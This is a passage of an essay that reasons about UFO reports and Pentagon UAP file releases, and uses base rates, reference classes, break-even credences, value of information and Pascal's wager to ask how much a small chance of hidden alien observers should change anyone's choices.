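A 2023 radar case suggested a startling speed, but the data were too sparse to confirm it. IBTimes UK's *Unsealed US UFO Files Detail 1,650 Mph Radar Track* (2026) describes eight returns that a civilian radar picked up over the western United States, spread across 38.5 miles and 84 seconds. If one object caused all eight, it was flying at 1,650 miles an hour or more. But the radar swept the sky only once every 12 seconds, so it could not show whether the returns came from one object or several, and the speed calculation is valid only if there was one.

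AARO received some reports from near military sites and critical infrastructure that seemed to describe abilities beyond any known technology, but no technical data came with them. You would expect this if the objects were ordinary, because good data would have let AARO identify them. You would also expect it if something remarkable flew past when no good sensor was pointing at it, and AARO can't tell from a written account which happened.

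Some open cases deserve attention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* describes a Navy report of roughly 100 objects in the air and two craft on the water, probably uncrewed. AARO is still investigating. A swarm of drones would be serious for the Navy, but much less surprising than alien probes.

### The 20 percent of 1952

Older figures seem to show a larger share of unexplained reports. In 2026 the Pentagon released a recording of a March 1952 talk by Captain Edward Ruppelt on the US Air Force's reorganised UFO investigation. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force had reviewed about 800 cases and that about 20 percent remained unexplained after technical analysis. Ruppelt said these came from credible military personnel, commercial pilots and other qualified observers. According to *Achte UFO-Tranche*, an article on the German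 news site F-NEWS, CIA papers from the same year also list about 20 percent of some 1,500 reports since 1947 as unexplained.

The comparison with today's figures depends on which cases you count. AARO left 63 percent of its new reports unexplained in the latest year, counting both archived cases and those under further analysis, which is triple the 1952 share. If you leave out the archived cases, 9 of the 126 cases with enough data to assess needed further analysis. That is about 7 percent, almost two thirds below the 1952 share. Neither change is strong evidence about what was in the sky, because the two offices sorted their cases differently.

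The CIA didn't take the 20 percent as a sign of visitors. F-NEWS reports that an August 1952 briefing by the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence found no evidence that the objects were Soviet or extraterrestrial, and recommended no further action.

### The 2026 file releases

The public can now read many of the unresolved cases. On 8 May 2026 the Pentagon began publishing files under the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE). It published the eighth batch on 20 November and is preparing another, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Releases Seventh Batch of Declassified UAP Files* puts the total at 478 files after the seventh batch. The eighth added 40 documents and three videos, bringing the total to about 520.

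The number of files is poor evidence of how many strange objects there are. The Pentagon describes them as "unresolved cases", so they leave out most of the reports that investigators explained. Someone who read all 520 would get a very misleading idea of how a typical report turns out. A few older files include ordinary explanations, such as a cloud, a meteor or the planet Mars, and many others are administrative papers that don't describe a sighting.

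The main case in the seventh batch of UFO files is a matt black triangle that federal agents said they saw over a secure site in the western United States. F-NEWS's *Was Experten und Skeptiker aus der siebten UFO-Tranche machen* (2026) reports that the files contain no radar data and no photograph of the object, only drawings laid over pictures of the landscape. The FBI and AARO also give different figures for its speed and how long it was there. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who takes the possibility of alien technology seriously, said this kind of data was not enough and asked for better sensors where people report sightings.

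AARO warns that a witness's description is an interpretation, not a measurement. In an example from the eighth batch, a team visited a Utah ranch with a reputation for strange events in 2009, and six people looked at a bright, stationary light through night-vision equipment. Two saw a rectangle, two saw a circle, one saw an oval and one saw a diamond. Their accounts are good evidence that there was a light, but if only the person who saw a diamond had written a report, readers might have concluded that it was a diamond-shaped craft.

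The same files include an earlier case of a senior politician impressed by secret UFO research. In June 2009 Harry Reid, then Senate majority leader, asked the Pentagon to restrict access to parts of the programme behind the ranch visit. He cited "highly sensitive, unconventional aerospace-related findings", according to IBTimes UK. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which ran the programme, refused because the research didn't justify the restrictions. That spring the contractor had drawn up plans for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue", but the released files don't establish that anyone built it or had anything to store there.

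Burchett may have seen better evidence than Reid had, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often alarmed politicians are right. But Reid's case makes Burchett's alarm weaker evidence, because it shows that a senior politician can find research momentous even when the agency that paid for it is unimpressed.

### Complaints about AARO

All of this depends on AARO investigating properly and reporting honestly, which its critics doubt. The news site Public accuses it of "either covering up or making serious errors" in important cases. Public also says that the first volume of AARO's history of government UFO work left out a lot of relevant information, and that AARO still hasn't released unredacted versions of earlier memos. AARO's director promised the second volume for early 2025, but it had not appeared when the Pentagon published its third batch of files in 2026.

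Public also points to apparent mistakes in the AARO director's account of a 2023 case in which federal agents described a large orb launching smaller ones. He wrote that there were six witnesses, but the release contains statements from only five. He also wrote that there was no video, although one witness said there was.

These are fair reasons to put less trust in AARO's summaries. If AARO were hiding its strangest cases, its published totals could look the same, so they can't refute the accusation. But a missing statement and a late report are also common in offices with nothing to hide, so they are weak evidence of a cover-up. They are even weaker evidence of aliens, because officials could be hiding American technology or their own poor work.

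Because there are thousands of satellites, the satellite software might also sometimes find one in roughly the right place by coincidence. To judge the 238 flares properly, we would need to know the software's false positive rate, which is how often it finds a match for a random time and direction. AARO expresses high confidence in its flare findings but does not give this rate. It does publish images and calculations for some famous cases, including the "Go Fast" video, so outsiders can check those.

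### When people say that other people are watching them

AARO has never confirmed an exotic case, so its records can't show what a mixture of true and false claims looks like, but claims about human watchers can. Stalking is common. *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) cites conservative estimates that 8 percent of women and 2 percent of men experience it at some point. Usually there is one stalker, but some people say that a large, organised group is following them, which they call group-stalking or gang-stalking.

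Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, compared reports of stalking by a group with reports of stalking by one person. People who considered themselves victims of stalking filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. Of the 1,040 who met the researchers' definition, 128 (12.3 percent) reported a group. The researchers then picked 128 people at random from those who reported a single stalker. They judged that all 128 people who reported a group were likely to be delusional, compared with 5 of the 128 (3.9 percent) who reported a single stalker.

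If the study is right, and if you could treat its respondents as typical, a claim to have a stalker has about a 16 percent chance of being delusional when you know nothing else about it. In the study, 12.3 percent of such claims involve groups, and nearly all of those are delusional, as are 3.9 percent of the rest. If the person says the stalker is one individual, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If they say it is an organised group, it rises to nearly 100 percent. Whether they describe one person or a group makes more difference than almost anything you could learn from how sincere they seem.

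Researchers judged all 128 group-stalking claims delusional, but nobody investigated each case. The respondents were anonymous and had chosen to take part. Lange, Houran and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data in *Haunted people syndrome revisited* and noted that the original researchers had not matched the two groups, and that those who reported group-stalking were about seven years older on average. They list the reasons for thinking the group claims delusional, which are that the people making them had symptoms of depression and trauma, generally couldn't name anyone in charge, and had no evidence of who was behind it. In ordinary stalking cases, about 80 percent of victims know who the stalker is.

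Some of these reasons are weaker than they look, because real stalking also causes depression and trauma, and a competent secret group would keep its victim from being able to name its leader. Even if all 128 judgements were correct, the calculation used for AARO's 370 cases would allow for up to 2.3 percent of such claims to be true, so the study is much better evidence that they are very rarely true than that they are never true.

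There are stronger reasons to doubt most of these claims. Following one person around the clock takes a lot of labour, and people who report group-stalking often describe thousands of participants. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* finds that the evidence often consists of small, harmless acts, such as strangers clearing their throats or giving someone a dirty look. Strangers do these things about as often whether or not anyone is organising them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A long list of such incidents is therefore hardly better evidence than a single one, even though it feels like overwhelming proof.

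The distress is real, and acting on the belief can be disastrous. Sheridan and colleagues cite a study of four men who believed organised groups were targeting them and who together killed 28 people. Such violence appears to be rare.

### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the group of similar cases from which you take a base rate. The stalking figures show how much the base rate depends on which class you choose. "People who say that someone is watching them" is too broad, because it mixes claims that are usually true with claims that almost never are. Narrowing the class helps when a detail changes how often such claims are true, or how easily they arise when they are false. The number of supposed watchers changes both. But if you keep adding details, you soon have a class with only one member, which can't give you a base rate.

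How likely a report is to be true also depends on where it is made. In a country where the secret police follow dissidents in teams, a dissident who reports being followed by a team may well be right, and the rate from an online questionnaire would be a poor guide.

A strange light is better compared with other strange lights that investigators have followed up, and AARO's files have many of those. People who argue about UFOs often choose a comparison that suits them instead. A believer may point out that trained pilots are usually right about what they see in the air, but most of what they see is other aircraft, which are common and familiar. A sceptic may compare UFO witnesses with people who have delusions of persecution, but a pilot can mistake a satellite for a craft without being ill.

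Burchett's story about strange machinery is a different kind of report, because it is about what someone inside the government knows. AARO invites people with first-hand knowledge of government UFO programmes to contact it through a secure form. In the latest year 262 people did. AARO judged that 255 were outside its remit and thought the other seven had claims worth an interview. Very few people who come forward seem to have the kind of knowledge AARO is looking for, though an out-of-scope message isn't necessarily false. AARO also says there is no evidence that the government or any company has ever captured material from a UAP.

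No reference class contains a confirmed alien probe. AARO's records can be used to estimate how often people mistake satellites for something stranger, which helps with the denominator of the likelihood ratio. With no confirmed cases to count, the prior for how often aliens visit planets like ours still has to come from arguments like Vinding's and Hanson's.

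## Choosing a response when the stakes are ordinary

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease without being sure the patient has it. *Rational decision making in medicine* bases this decision on a threshold, a probability of disease above which treatment is the better choice. Someone deciding how to respond to a possible hidden observer can work out a threshold in the same way.

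### The break-even credence

Suppose a response costs c if there is no observer and gains b if there is one, both compared with changing nothing. At a credence of p, its expected gain is pb − (1 − p)c. This is positive when:

p > c/(b + c)

The right-hand side is the *break-even credence*. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the medical version, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced. In it, c is the net harm of treating a healthy patient and b is the net benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold varies widely with the treatment. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because waiting could kill the patient, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

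In the rented room, moving leaves the guest 7 worse off if the old room has no camera and 193 better off if it has one, so the break-even probability of a camera is 7/200, or 3.5 percent. After the phone's alarm, the probability is 5.1 percent, which is high enough to justify moving for this guest but not for the guest who minds cameras less, whose break-even probability is 11 percent.

The next table applies the rule to someone who has just heard Burchett's warnings. The invented figures count days of ordinary life gained or lost over several years. The last two columns use Sumner's 1 percent and the 17 percent that Vinding reached by assuming that there have been truly unusual sightings.

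| Response | Cost if there is no observer (c) | Gain if there is one (b) | Break-even credence | Expected gain at 1% | Expected gain at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Fear: lie awake | 60 | −60 | never pays | −60 | −60 |
| Fear: build a shelter that works | 60 | 300 | 16.7% | −56.4 | +1.2 |
| Accommodation: drop a doubtful project that aliens would make pointless | 0.1 | 15 | 0.7% | +0.05 | +2.5 |
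| Accommodation: give up your career to worship the aliens | 200 | 100 | 66.7% | −197 | −149 |

At a credence of 1 percent, dropping the doubtful project is the only response that beats changing nothing. The expected gain is a little over an hour, and it is positive because the project was barely worth doing anyway. At 17 percent, the shelter passes its break-even credence, so it also beats changing nothing, but someone who could do only one of the two should still drop the project. A response can pass its break-even credence without being the best one available.

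The table also favors building the shelter, because it assumes that any observer would be an attacker that a shelter could keep out. If only one in five observers were such an attacker, a person would need to be 83 percent sure that an observer is here before building a shelter.

### The smoke detector principle

The best case for fear comes from Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he imagines someone who hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The runner uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so c is 100 and b is 9,900, and running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 noises are harmless, and running from all 100 uses as many calories as one attack would take. Anyone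 who hears a slightly more suspicious noise is therefore better off running, even though there is almost certainly no lion.

Smoke alarms work on the same principle. Johnson and colleagues (2013) point out that engineers make them sensitive enough to go off when you burn toast, because missing a real fire is a much worse error than a false alarm.

Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that when he first worked out how many false alarms this implies, he didn't believe the answer. His 2005 paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives an example in which a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and dangerous and harmless noises overlap in loudness. If the two kinds are equally common, an animal's best policy is to flee from over 99 percent of harmless noises, and half of all its flights are false alarms. If only one noise in ten is dangerous,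 the animal should ignore a few more noises, but 89 percent of its flights are false alarms.

A frightened believer can therefore admit that most reported UFOs are satellites and still argue for precautions. If an attack would be terrible and the precautions take little effort or money, they may be worth taking even after many false alarms.

But the principle depends on the defence working. Nesse's general rule, in *What's Your Law?* (2004), is that a defence is worth using when it does less harm than it is expected to prevent. His lion example assumes that running gives complete protection. If running saves you from only 5 percent of lions, it is worth doing only when the chance of a lion is above 20 percent. If it saves you from fewer than 1 percent, it isn't worth the energy even when you are certain a lion is there.

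Fear of aliens is hard to defend because, if they are as powerful as Burchett says, neither building a shelter nor losing sleep would help. Cowen thinks it makes no sense "to start waving around a sword" at alien probes. Fear of human observers is easier to defend, because people can cover a camera or change rooms.

The losses from caution can also build up unnoticed. Nesse's example is the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. If a parking space is worth $10 a day, the ban is justified only if a blocked hydrant would cause more than $1 million of damage on average when firefighters need it. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Similarly, the harm from one bad night after a report is small, but it adds up over years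 of bad nights.

According to Nesse, a panic attack can also make another more likely when people react to it as if they had met a real danger. Someone frightened by a UFO story may start to count the fright as a close call, though the fright has a likelihood ratio of about 1 because the story would have been just as frightening if it were false.

Alarm is most useful when there is no time to check. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* explains, in its account of Nesse's work, that an impala with plenty of time could find out what made a noise before deciding whether to run. Americans have been reporting strange objects to their government since the 1940s, and nothing in the reports suggests that people have to act immediately.

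### Choices of degree

Many decisions are a matter of degree, unlike the choice between running and staying. A person can work slightly less, save slightly more or give slightly less to a space programme. Because these decisions don't require credence to reach a threshold, even a small credence usually justifies some adjustment.

Let x be the effort someone puts into their ambitions, with 100 as the best level if there is no observer. U0(x) is the utility of that effort without an observer, and U1(x) is its utility with one. The person should choose the x that maximises:

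(1 − p)U0(x) + pU1(x)

U0, the payoff with no observer, is flat at its best effort level, 100. If it were still rising there, more effort would be better, and if it were falling, less would be. A small move away from 100 therefore lowers U0 very little. U1, the payoff with an observer, is usually not flat at 100, because an observer would change what effort is worth, so a small move in the right direction raises U1 straight away.

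Suppose a move of d away from 100 costs kd²/2 if there is no observer, where k measures how sharply U0 curves. If U1 has a slope of s at 100, the same move gains about sd if there is one. For small p, the expected gain is therefore about psd − kd²/2, which is highest when:

d = ps/k, with an expected gain of p²s²/(2k)

The best adjustment grows in proportion to p, but the gain from making it grows with p².

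For example, let U0 = −(x − 100)²/2, so that k is 1, and let U1 have a slope of −10 at 100, so that with an observer present, utility falls at a rate of 10 per extra point of effort. At a 1 percent credence that an observer is present, the best level of effort falls by 0.1, and making that adjustment raises expected utility by 0.005. The table shows the results for other credences, assuming that U1 curves in the same way as U0.

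| Credence that there is an observer | Best level of effort | Expected gain from adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.99 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 99.9 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 99 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 50 |

This helps reconcile Cowen's doubts about changing nothing with his advice that most people carry on as they are. The best adjustment isn't zero, but nobody knows their ideal level of effort to within a tenth of a percent, and a gain of 0.005 isn't worth five minutes of thought.

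Overreacting is much worse than not reacting. At a credence of 1 percent, cutting effort by 0.2 instead of 0.1 cancels the gain from adjusting. Someone who cuts effort to 90, as if the probes were certainly there, has an expected loss of 49, almost 10,000 times what the right adjustment would have gained. The exaggerated answers that Cowen got lead to this kind of loss.

The calculation also assumes that the person was already at the best level. Cowen points out that many people weren't, and says they should still become more ambitious, just slightly less so than he would otherwise have advised. In the example, someone at 90 should go up to 99.9 instead of 100. The move gains about 49, and the aliens make almost no difference to it.

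The method fails for choices that can't be scaled down. The Common Reader, answering Cowen's earlier question about disruptive aliens who are definitely coming, considers a job with lower pay but better prospects, more gold and bonds, and perhaps a move to New Zealand or Slovakia. A person with a credence of 1 percent can buy a hundredth of the gold they would buy if they were certain, but they have to either move or stay. To decide whether to move, they have to go back to the break-even credence, which is likely to be high.

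It also fails for people who are already at a limit. Most people spend nothing on preparing for aliens, and they can't spend less. If a dollar of preparation is wasted without an observer and brings a net gain of $20 with one, the best amount to spend is zero at any credence below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

The approximation also fails when the stakes are very large. If the slope of U1 were −10,000 instead of −10, the formula would reduce effort to zero at a credence of 1 percent. Whether tiny probabilities of enormous losses should determine a choice this way is a separate problem.

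### Cowen's case for slightly lower ambition

Cowen's recommendation on Marginal Revolution depends on U1 having a negative slope, so that ambition is worth less if aliens are here. He gives several scenarios to support this, but not all of them imply it.

In one scenario, the aliens destroy us and our current work is lost. This possibility lowers the value of work that takes a long time to produce results. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that aliens are here and, if they are, a 10 percent chance that they will destroy us within 30 years. A project that produces results only at the end of that time loses 0.1 percent of its expected value. A 40-year-old is far more likely to die of ordinary causes in the same period. The scenario gives no reason to put less effort into work that will produce results this year. It also assumes that our efforts can't change the outcome, whereas Disassociated's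 argument for working harder assumes that they can.

In another scenario, the aliens do us no harm but cap what we can achieve, for instance by keeping us on Earth. Cowen concludes that people should invest less in the space programme and keep most of their local ambitions unchanged. He adds that they might become more ambitious about keeping the Earth safe, since they would have less hope of escaping it. That is good advice for someone who believes in the cap. It is a reason to move effort from rockets to pandemic prevention, though total effort could go up or down.

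Cowen also suggests that the aliens could be "saviors of last resort", which would make our own efforts less necessary, but only against the disasters they would save us from. In an earlier newspaper column, *If the Pentagon Takes UFOs Seriously, So Should Markets*, he observes that the aliens have given us neither a cure for cancer nor world peace. If they would step in only to prevent extinction, a cancer researcher has no reason to slow down. Even someone working to prevent extinction should be careful about relying on a rescue, because it would be much worse if the rescue didn't come than if their work turned out to be unnecessary.

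His most general argument is that any aliens who reached us must be very powerful, so human efforts matter less overall than we thought. But a nurse's work helps her patients just as much whether or not there is a probe overhead. Powerful aliens lower the value of your work only if they do the same work better, undo it, or make you care less about the result. The argument is strongest for people who want to shape the distant future of the galaxy, because a civilisation that already exists out there could easily override them.

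Cowen applies the same reasoning in reverse. If you came to believe we are the only intelligent beings in the galaxy, he says, you should arguably raise your ambitions, because fewer outside forces could stop you. This is consistent, since if evidence for visitors lowers ambition, evidence against them must raise it. But people who start with a 1 percent belief in visitors have already planned almost entirely for a world without them, so ruling visitors out would raise their effort only from 99.9 back to 100.

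Even when effort becomes less productive, people don't always put in less. A saver who learns that her pension fund will grow more slowly may save more, because she still wants to retire at 65. Cowen similarly argues against cutting ambition by much, because people may need plenty of energy to deal with the changes that aliens, or even the belief in aliens, would bring.

The scenarios give a fairly good reason to shift some effort away from projects that aliens might block, such as settling Mars. They give a weaker reason to be less ambitious in general, so they should matter less to someone planning an ordinary project, such as opening a bakery.

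### When even the direction is unclear

Vinding considers what nearby aliens would mean for people trying to improve the world on a large scale. He thinks the possibility deserves study even at a credence of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, although he would usually give it only weak to modest weight in decisions.

He suggests that if aliens are here, they are probably far more powerful than we are and want to stay that way. We might then affect the distant future mostly by influencing them. He thinks we could change what they expect from other civilisations. Preparing to fight them might make them slightly more likely to expect conflict elsewhere, while showing that we are willing to cooperate might lead them to expect more cooperation.

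One objection is that the aliens would know we were trying to influence them and discount our behaviour. Vinding replies that it would still be some evidence about how real civilisations act when they are uncertain. This is plausible, but the effect would be small if the aliens have watched us for a long time, since they would learn far more from thousands of years of human history than from one deliberate show of friendliness.

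It also isn't clear which way we should try to influence any aliens watching us. Encouraging cooperation seems the obvious choice, but Vinding points out that preparing them for conflict might be better if they would need to defeat much worse civilisations further away.

The implications Vinding draws for the near and far future also conflict. If the aliens have largely decided the long-term future, people who want to do good should put more effort into helping those who need help now. But our influence seems greatest in futures that humans control, which is a reason to plan as if there were no aliens. The aliens would also already have the power to shape a large part of the universe, a power humans may never have, so even a slight influence on them could matter more than a large influence on our descendants. Vinding doesn't endorse this last argument, but he thinks it is worth considering.

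When the direction is uncertain, the slope of U1 should be a probability-weighted average. Suppose that, if there is an observer, the slope has a 60 percent chance of being −10 and a 40 percent chance of being +10. The average is −2. At a credence of 1 percent, the best adjustment falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the expected gain falls to 0.0002, a twenty-fifth of what it was when the direction was known.

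If the two directions are equally likely, the average slope is zero and the best response is to change nothing. This is true even for someone who is certain that the observer is there. If you learned that aliens were overhead but had no idea whether that made your work more or less valuable, you would have no reason to do more or less of it.

The average depends on how much is at stake in each direction as well as how likely each is. A 10 percent chance of a slope of +100 outweighs a 90 percent chance of −10. So a person may have reason to make an adjustment even if they think it will probably do harm.

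When the effects on the aliens cancel out, the choice depends on ordinary drawbacks and benefits. Preparing to fight the aliens is expensive, while cooperating with other people and helping people now are useful whether or not anyone is watching. Both are reasonable at almost any credence that aliens are watching, so the possibility of aliens adds very little to the case for them.

### Reacting to other people's reactions

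Cowen's best reason for doing something is that other people will react, and a panic could empty the supermarkets whether or not there are any aliens. Someone who thinks the chance of visitors is 1 in 10,000 might reasonably think the chance of a scare is 1 in 50, and prepare for the scare. Keeping some food and cash at home would help in any scare, from a bank failure to a storm, so it hardly matters how likely alien news would have to be to justify keeping them for that reason alone.

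In a column on markets, Cowen asks which prices would move if alien visitors became somewhat more likely. He imagines several senators announcing that they can't rule out alien visitors. He expects most prices to barely change, because even a million aliens living under the ocean wouldn't affect how many iPhones people buy. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, might jump and then settle once investors realised that the senators were merely puzzled.

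He would bet on defence stocks, whether or not anyone can defend against the aliens. His main prediction is a stronger dollar, partly because the American government seems to know most about UFOs and investors already treat the dollar as a safe place. He doesn't think anyone can insure against the aliens destroying us, since gold and Bitcoin would be useless afterwards.

Others expect far more disruption, but from a bigger announcement. In January 2026 Helen McCaw, a former Bank of England analyst, urged the bank's governor to plan for a White House statement that aliens exist. She warned of extreme swings in prices from "catastrophising or euphoria", according to The Independent's *Bank of England ‘must plan for a financial crisis triggered by Aliens’*. She thinks people might rush to buy gold, or might sell it if they expect new space technology to increase the supply of precious metals.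 An ordinary saver who agreed with her would still not know whether to buy gold. Her warning is more useful to a central bank, because a plan for keeping banks open in a panic works whether gold rises or falls.

The first release of Pentagon files in May 2026 was a weak test of Cowen's forecast. The Week's *UFOs* called it a "dud disclosure" and quoted commentators who found it anticlimactic. That fits his prediction that people would mostly shrug. However, the files contained no announcement as striking as the one he imagined, and a magazine's round-up of opinion doesn't measure prices.

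Correctly predicting a market reaction isn't enough to make money from it. Suppose a defence company's shares would be worth $100 each without an alien scare and $120 after one. If investors think the chance of a scare is 5 percent, they will already pay about $101. A buyer at that price gains nothing on average, unless she has a good reason to think the chance is higher than 5 percent.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are a more direct way to bet. Cryptoast's *Les États-Unis ont 26 % de chance de confirmer l’existence d’extraterrestres* reports that the chance on Polymarket that the American government would confirm that aliens exist before 2027 reached 26 percent within hours of Trump saying, in February 2026, that he would order the release of UFO files. By early October, a similar Polymarket contract, *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?*,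 was at 7 percent. An earlier version, which required confirmation by the end of June, had already settled as "No".

A contract that costs 7 cents and pays $1 breaks even if the chance of a qualifying official statement is 7 percent. A person can believe in visitors without expecting such a statement. Someone who puts the chance of visitors at 17 percent, and the chance that the government would admit their presence by December at 1 in 20 if they were here, should put the chance of winning this way at less than 1 percent. The rules also cover any definite official statement that extraterrestrial life exists, so the contract could pay out if officials announced the discovery of microbes on Mars, even if no aliens had visited Earth.

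The price can also mislead people who treat it as evidence. Someone on Kalshi, another prediction market, bet nearly $100,000 that the government would confirm alien life or technology by the end of the year. Another bet of almost twice that size followed 35 minutes later, possibly from the same person. Futurism's *Anonymous Kalshi User Makes Huge Bet* reports that no new revelation had come out just before the bets. An expert on prediction markets said the trader might be inexperienced or an insider. Inexperienced traders make odd bets whether or not aliens exist, so the bets were weak evidence. A trader could also place such a bet to make others follow.

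### When finding out more is worth the cost

In an earlier column, Cowen argues that UFO reports deserve close attention even if the chance that they reflect "something interesting" is 1 percent or less, because the information would be so valuable. He says that even people who think the reports are almost certainly nonsense have a case for investigating, as long as they aren't completely certain.

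That is true only if the answer could change what someone does. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out two thresholds for doctors who can order a test. The test is worth doing only if the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the upper threshold, she should treat without testing.

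For example, building the shelter from the earlier table loses 60 days if there is no attacker and gains 300 if there is one, so it is worth building if the probability of an attacker is above 16.7 percent. Suppose an investigation would find evidence of an attacker 90 percent of the time when there was one, and similar evidence 10 percent of the time when there was none. The value of the investigation is the largest number of days it would be worth spending on it.

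| Credence before investigating | Best choice without investigating | Credence if it finds evidence | Credence if it finds nothing | Value of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No shelter | 15.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 5% | No shelter | 32% | 0.6% | 7.8 days |
| 50% | Shelter | 90% | 10% | 12 days |
| 80% | Shelter | 97% | 31% | 0 |

At 5 percent, the investigation leads to a useful shelter 4.5 percent of the time, for an average gain of 13.5 days, and to a useless one 9.5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 5.7 days. The net gain is 7.8 days. At 2 percent, the investigation has no value for this decision, because the person wouldn't build a shelter whatever the result.

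A better investigation could change that, but when an observer is improbable, reducing false alarms adds far more value than catching the last few real cases. If the investigation found every real attacker but still gave false alarms 10 percent of the time, its value at 2 percent would rise only to 0.12 days. If it still missed one attacker in ten but gave false alarms only 1 percent of the time, its value would be 4.8 days. This supports Loeb's request for better sensors over a request for more witnesses.

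Vinding suggests some ways to investigate, such as looking for patterns in reported sightings near nuclear weapons, working out what we could infer about an observer's motives from its secrecy, and pointing advanced sensors at places with many sightings. He thinks at least some people should do this. That is a sensible division of labour because everyone can use the results of one good investigation, so it can be worthwhile for a society even if no single household would pay for it.

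Cowen's "something interesting" also includes Chinese or Russian craft that can outmanoeuvre the American military, and a secret American craft that military pilots don't know about. These are more likely than alien probes, and a navy that discovers foreign drones over its ships can do something about them. Investigating an unidentified object near a naval base can easily be worth the effort, even if we treat the chance of an alien craft as zero.

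For most other people, the easiest way to learn more is to wait. The Pentagon is still publishing its files, which the public can read for free. Waiting is a drawback only when there is something useful to do in the meantime, and a person who has already ruled out building a shelter or losing sleep isn't giving up much.

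## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Suppose a shelter loses you 60 days if there is no attacker and gains you 300 days if there is one. It is worth building only if your credence in an attacker is above 16.7 percent. If the gain were 60 million days, the break-even credence would drop to about 1 in a million, and if it were 60 trillion days, to about 1 in a trillion. A precaution against a powerful enough observer can therefore look worthwhile however unlikely the observer is. Philosophers call reasoning Pascalian when a tiny probability determines the choice because the stakes are enormous.

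Bigger claims are harder to believe, and this doubt usually protects us from being swayed by them, but it has to grow as fast as the claim does. If a claim puts N lives at stake and has probability p(N) of being true, the expected number of lives at stake is N × p(N). If adding a zero to N makes the claim ten times less likely, this product stays the same. If it makes the claim only half as likely, the product grows fivefold with every zero. For example, a threat to a thousand lives with a one-in-a-million chance of being true puts an expected 0.001 lives at stake. Adding seven zeros, with the probability halving each time, raises that to about 78.

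Some people who reject such arguments dispute the probability, saying that it falls faster as N grows than assumed or that opposite possibilities cancel out. Others accept the probability but deny that N × p(N) should determine what to do.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, left the best-known argument of this kind in notes for a book he never finished. He thought that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that we have to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the bet as a table, in which f1, f2 and f3 can be any finite numbers:

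| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If p is the probability that God exists and f1 is the finite payoff of wagering for God if he doesn't, wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected utility of wagering against God is finite. So you should wager for God even if you think his existence is extremely unlikely.

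The same table applies if a hidden observer, instead of God, could grant endless life to those who worship it. Cowen doesn't recommend praying to the aliens, but by this table he should, unless he is completely certain that no such observer exists.

The usual objection is that the table needs more columns. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue in just the same way. An unknown observer might reward worship or punish it:

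| | Observer rewards worship | Observer punishes worship | No such observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship | V − c | −V − c | −c |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here V is the size of the reward or punishment, and c is the value lost by worshipping. If an observer that rewards worship and one that punishes it are equally likely, V cancels out and worshipping has an expected loss of c. An observer that punishes worship isn't far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* considers a God who cares whether people believe in line with the evidence. An observer that takes trouble to hide may well dislike people who show that they have noticed it.

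Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. They favour gods with a religious tradition behind them, or a perfect being, because perfection is a simple idea that leaves few details to fill in. Neither argument helps with alien probes, because we have no tradition of dealing with them and nothing about a probe suggests perfection.

Still, this objection removes the stakes from the calculation only if the chances of reward and punishment are exactly equal. Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that an observer is here, and that, if it is, its chance of rewarding worship is one in a billion higher than its chance of punishing it. If V is 10^20 days of happy life, the expected value of worship is 10^−6 × 10^−9 × 10^20, or 100,000 days. When the stakes are enormous, even if finite, a difference in probability too small to notice can outweigh everything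 else you know.

The philosopher Alan Hájek raises a different problem for infinite stakes. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if you wager only if your lottery ticket wins. It is even true if you ignore the question and go out for a hamburger, because you might still end up a believer. Every act then has the same infinite expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to prefer any of them.

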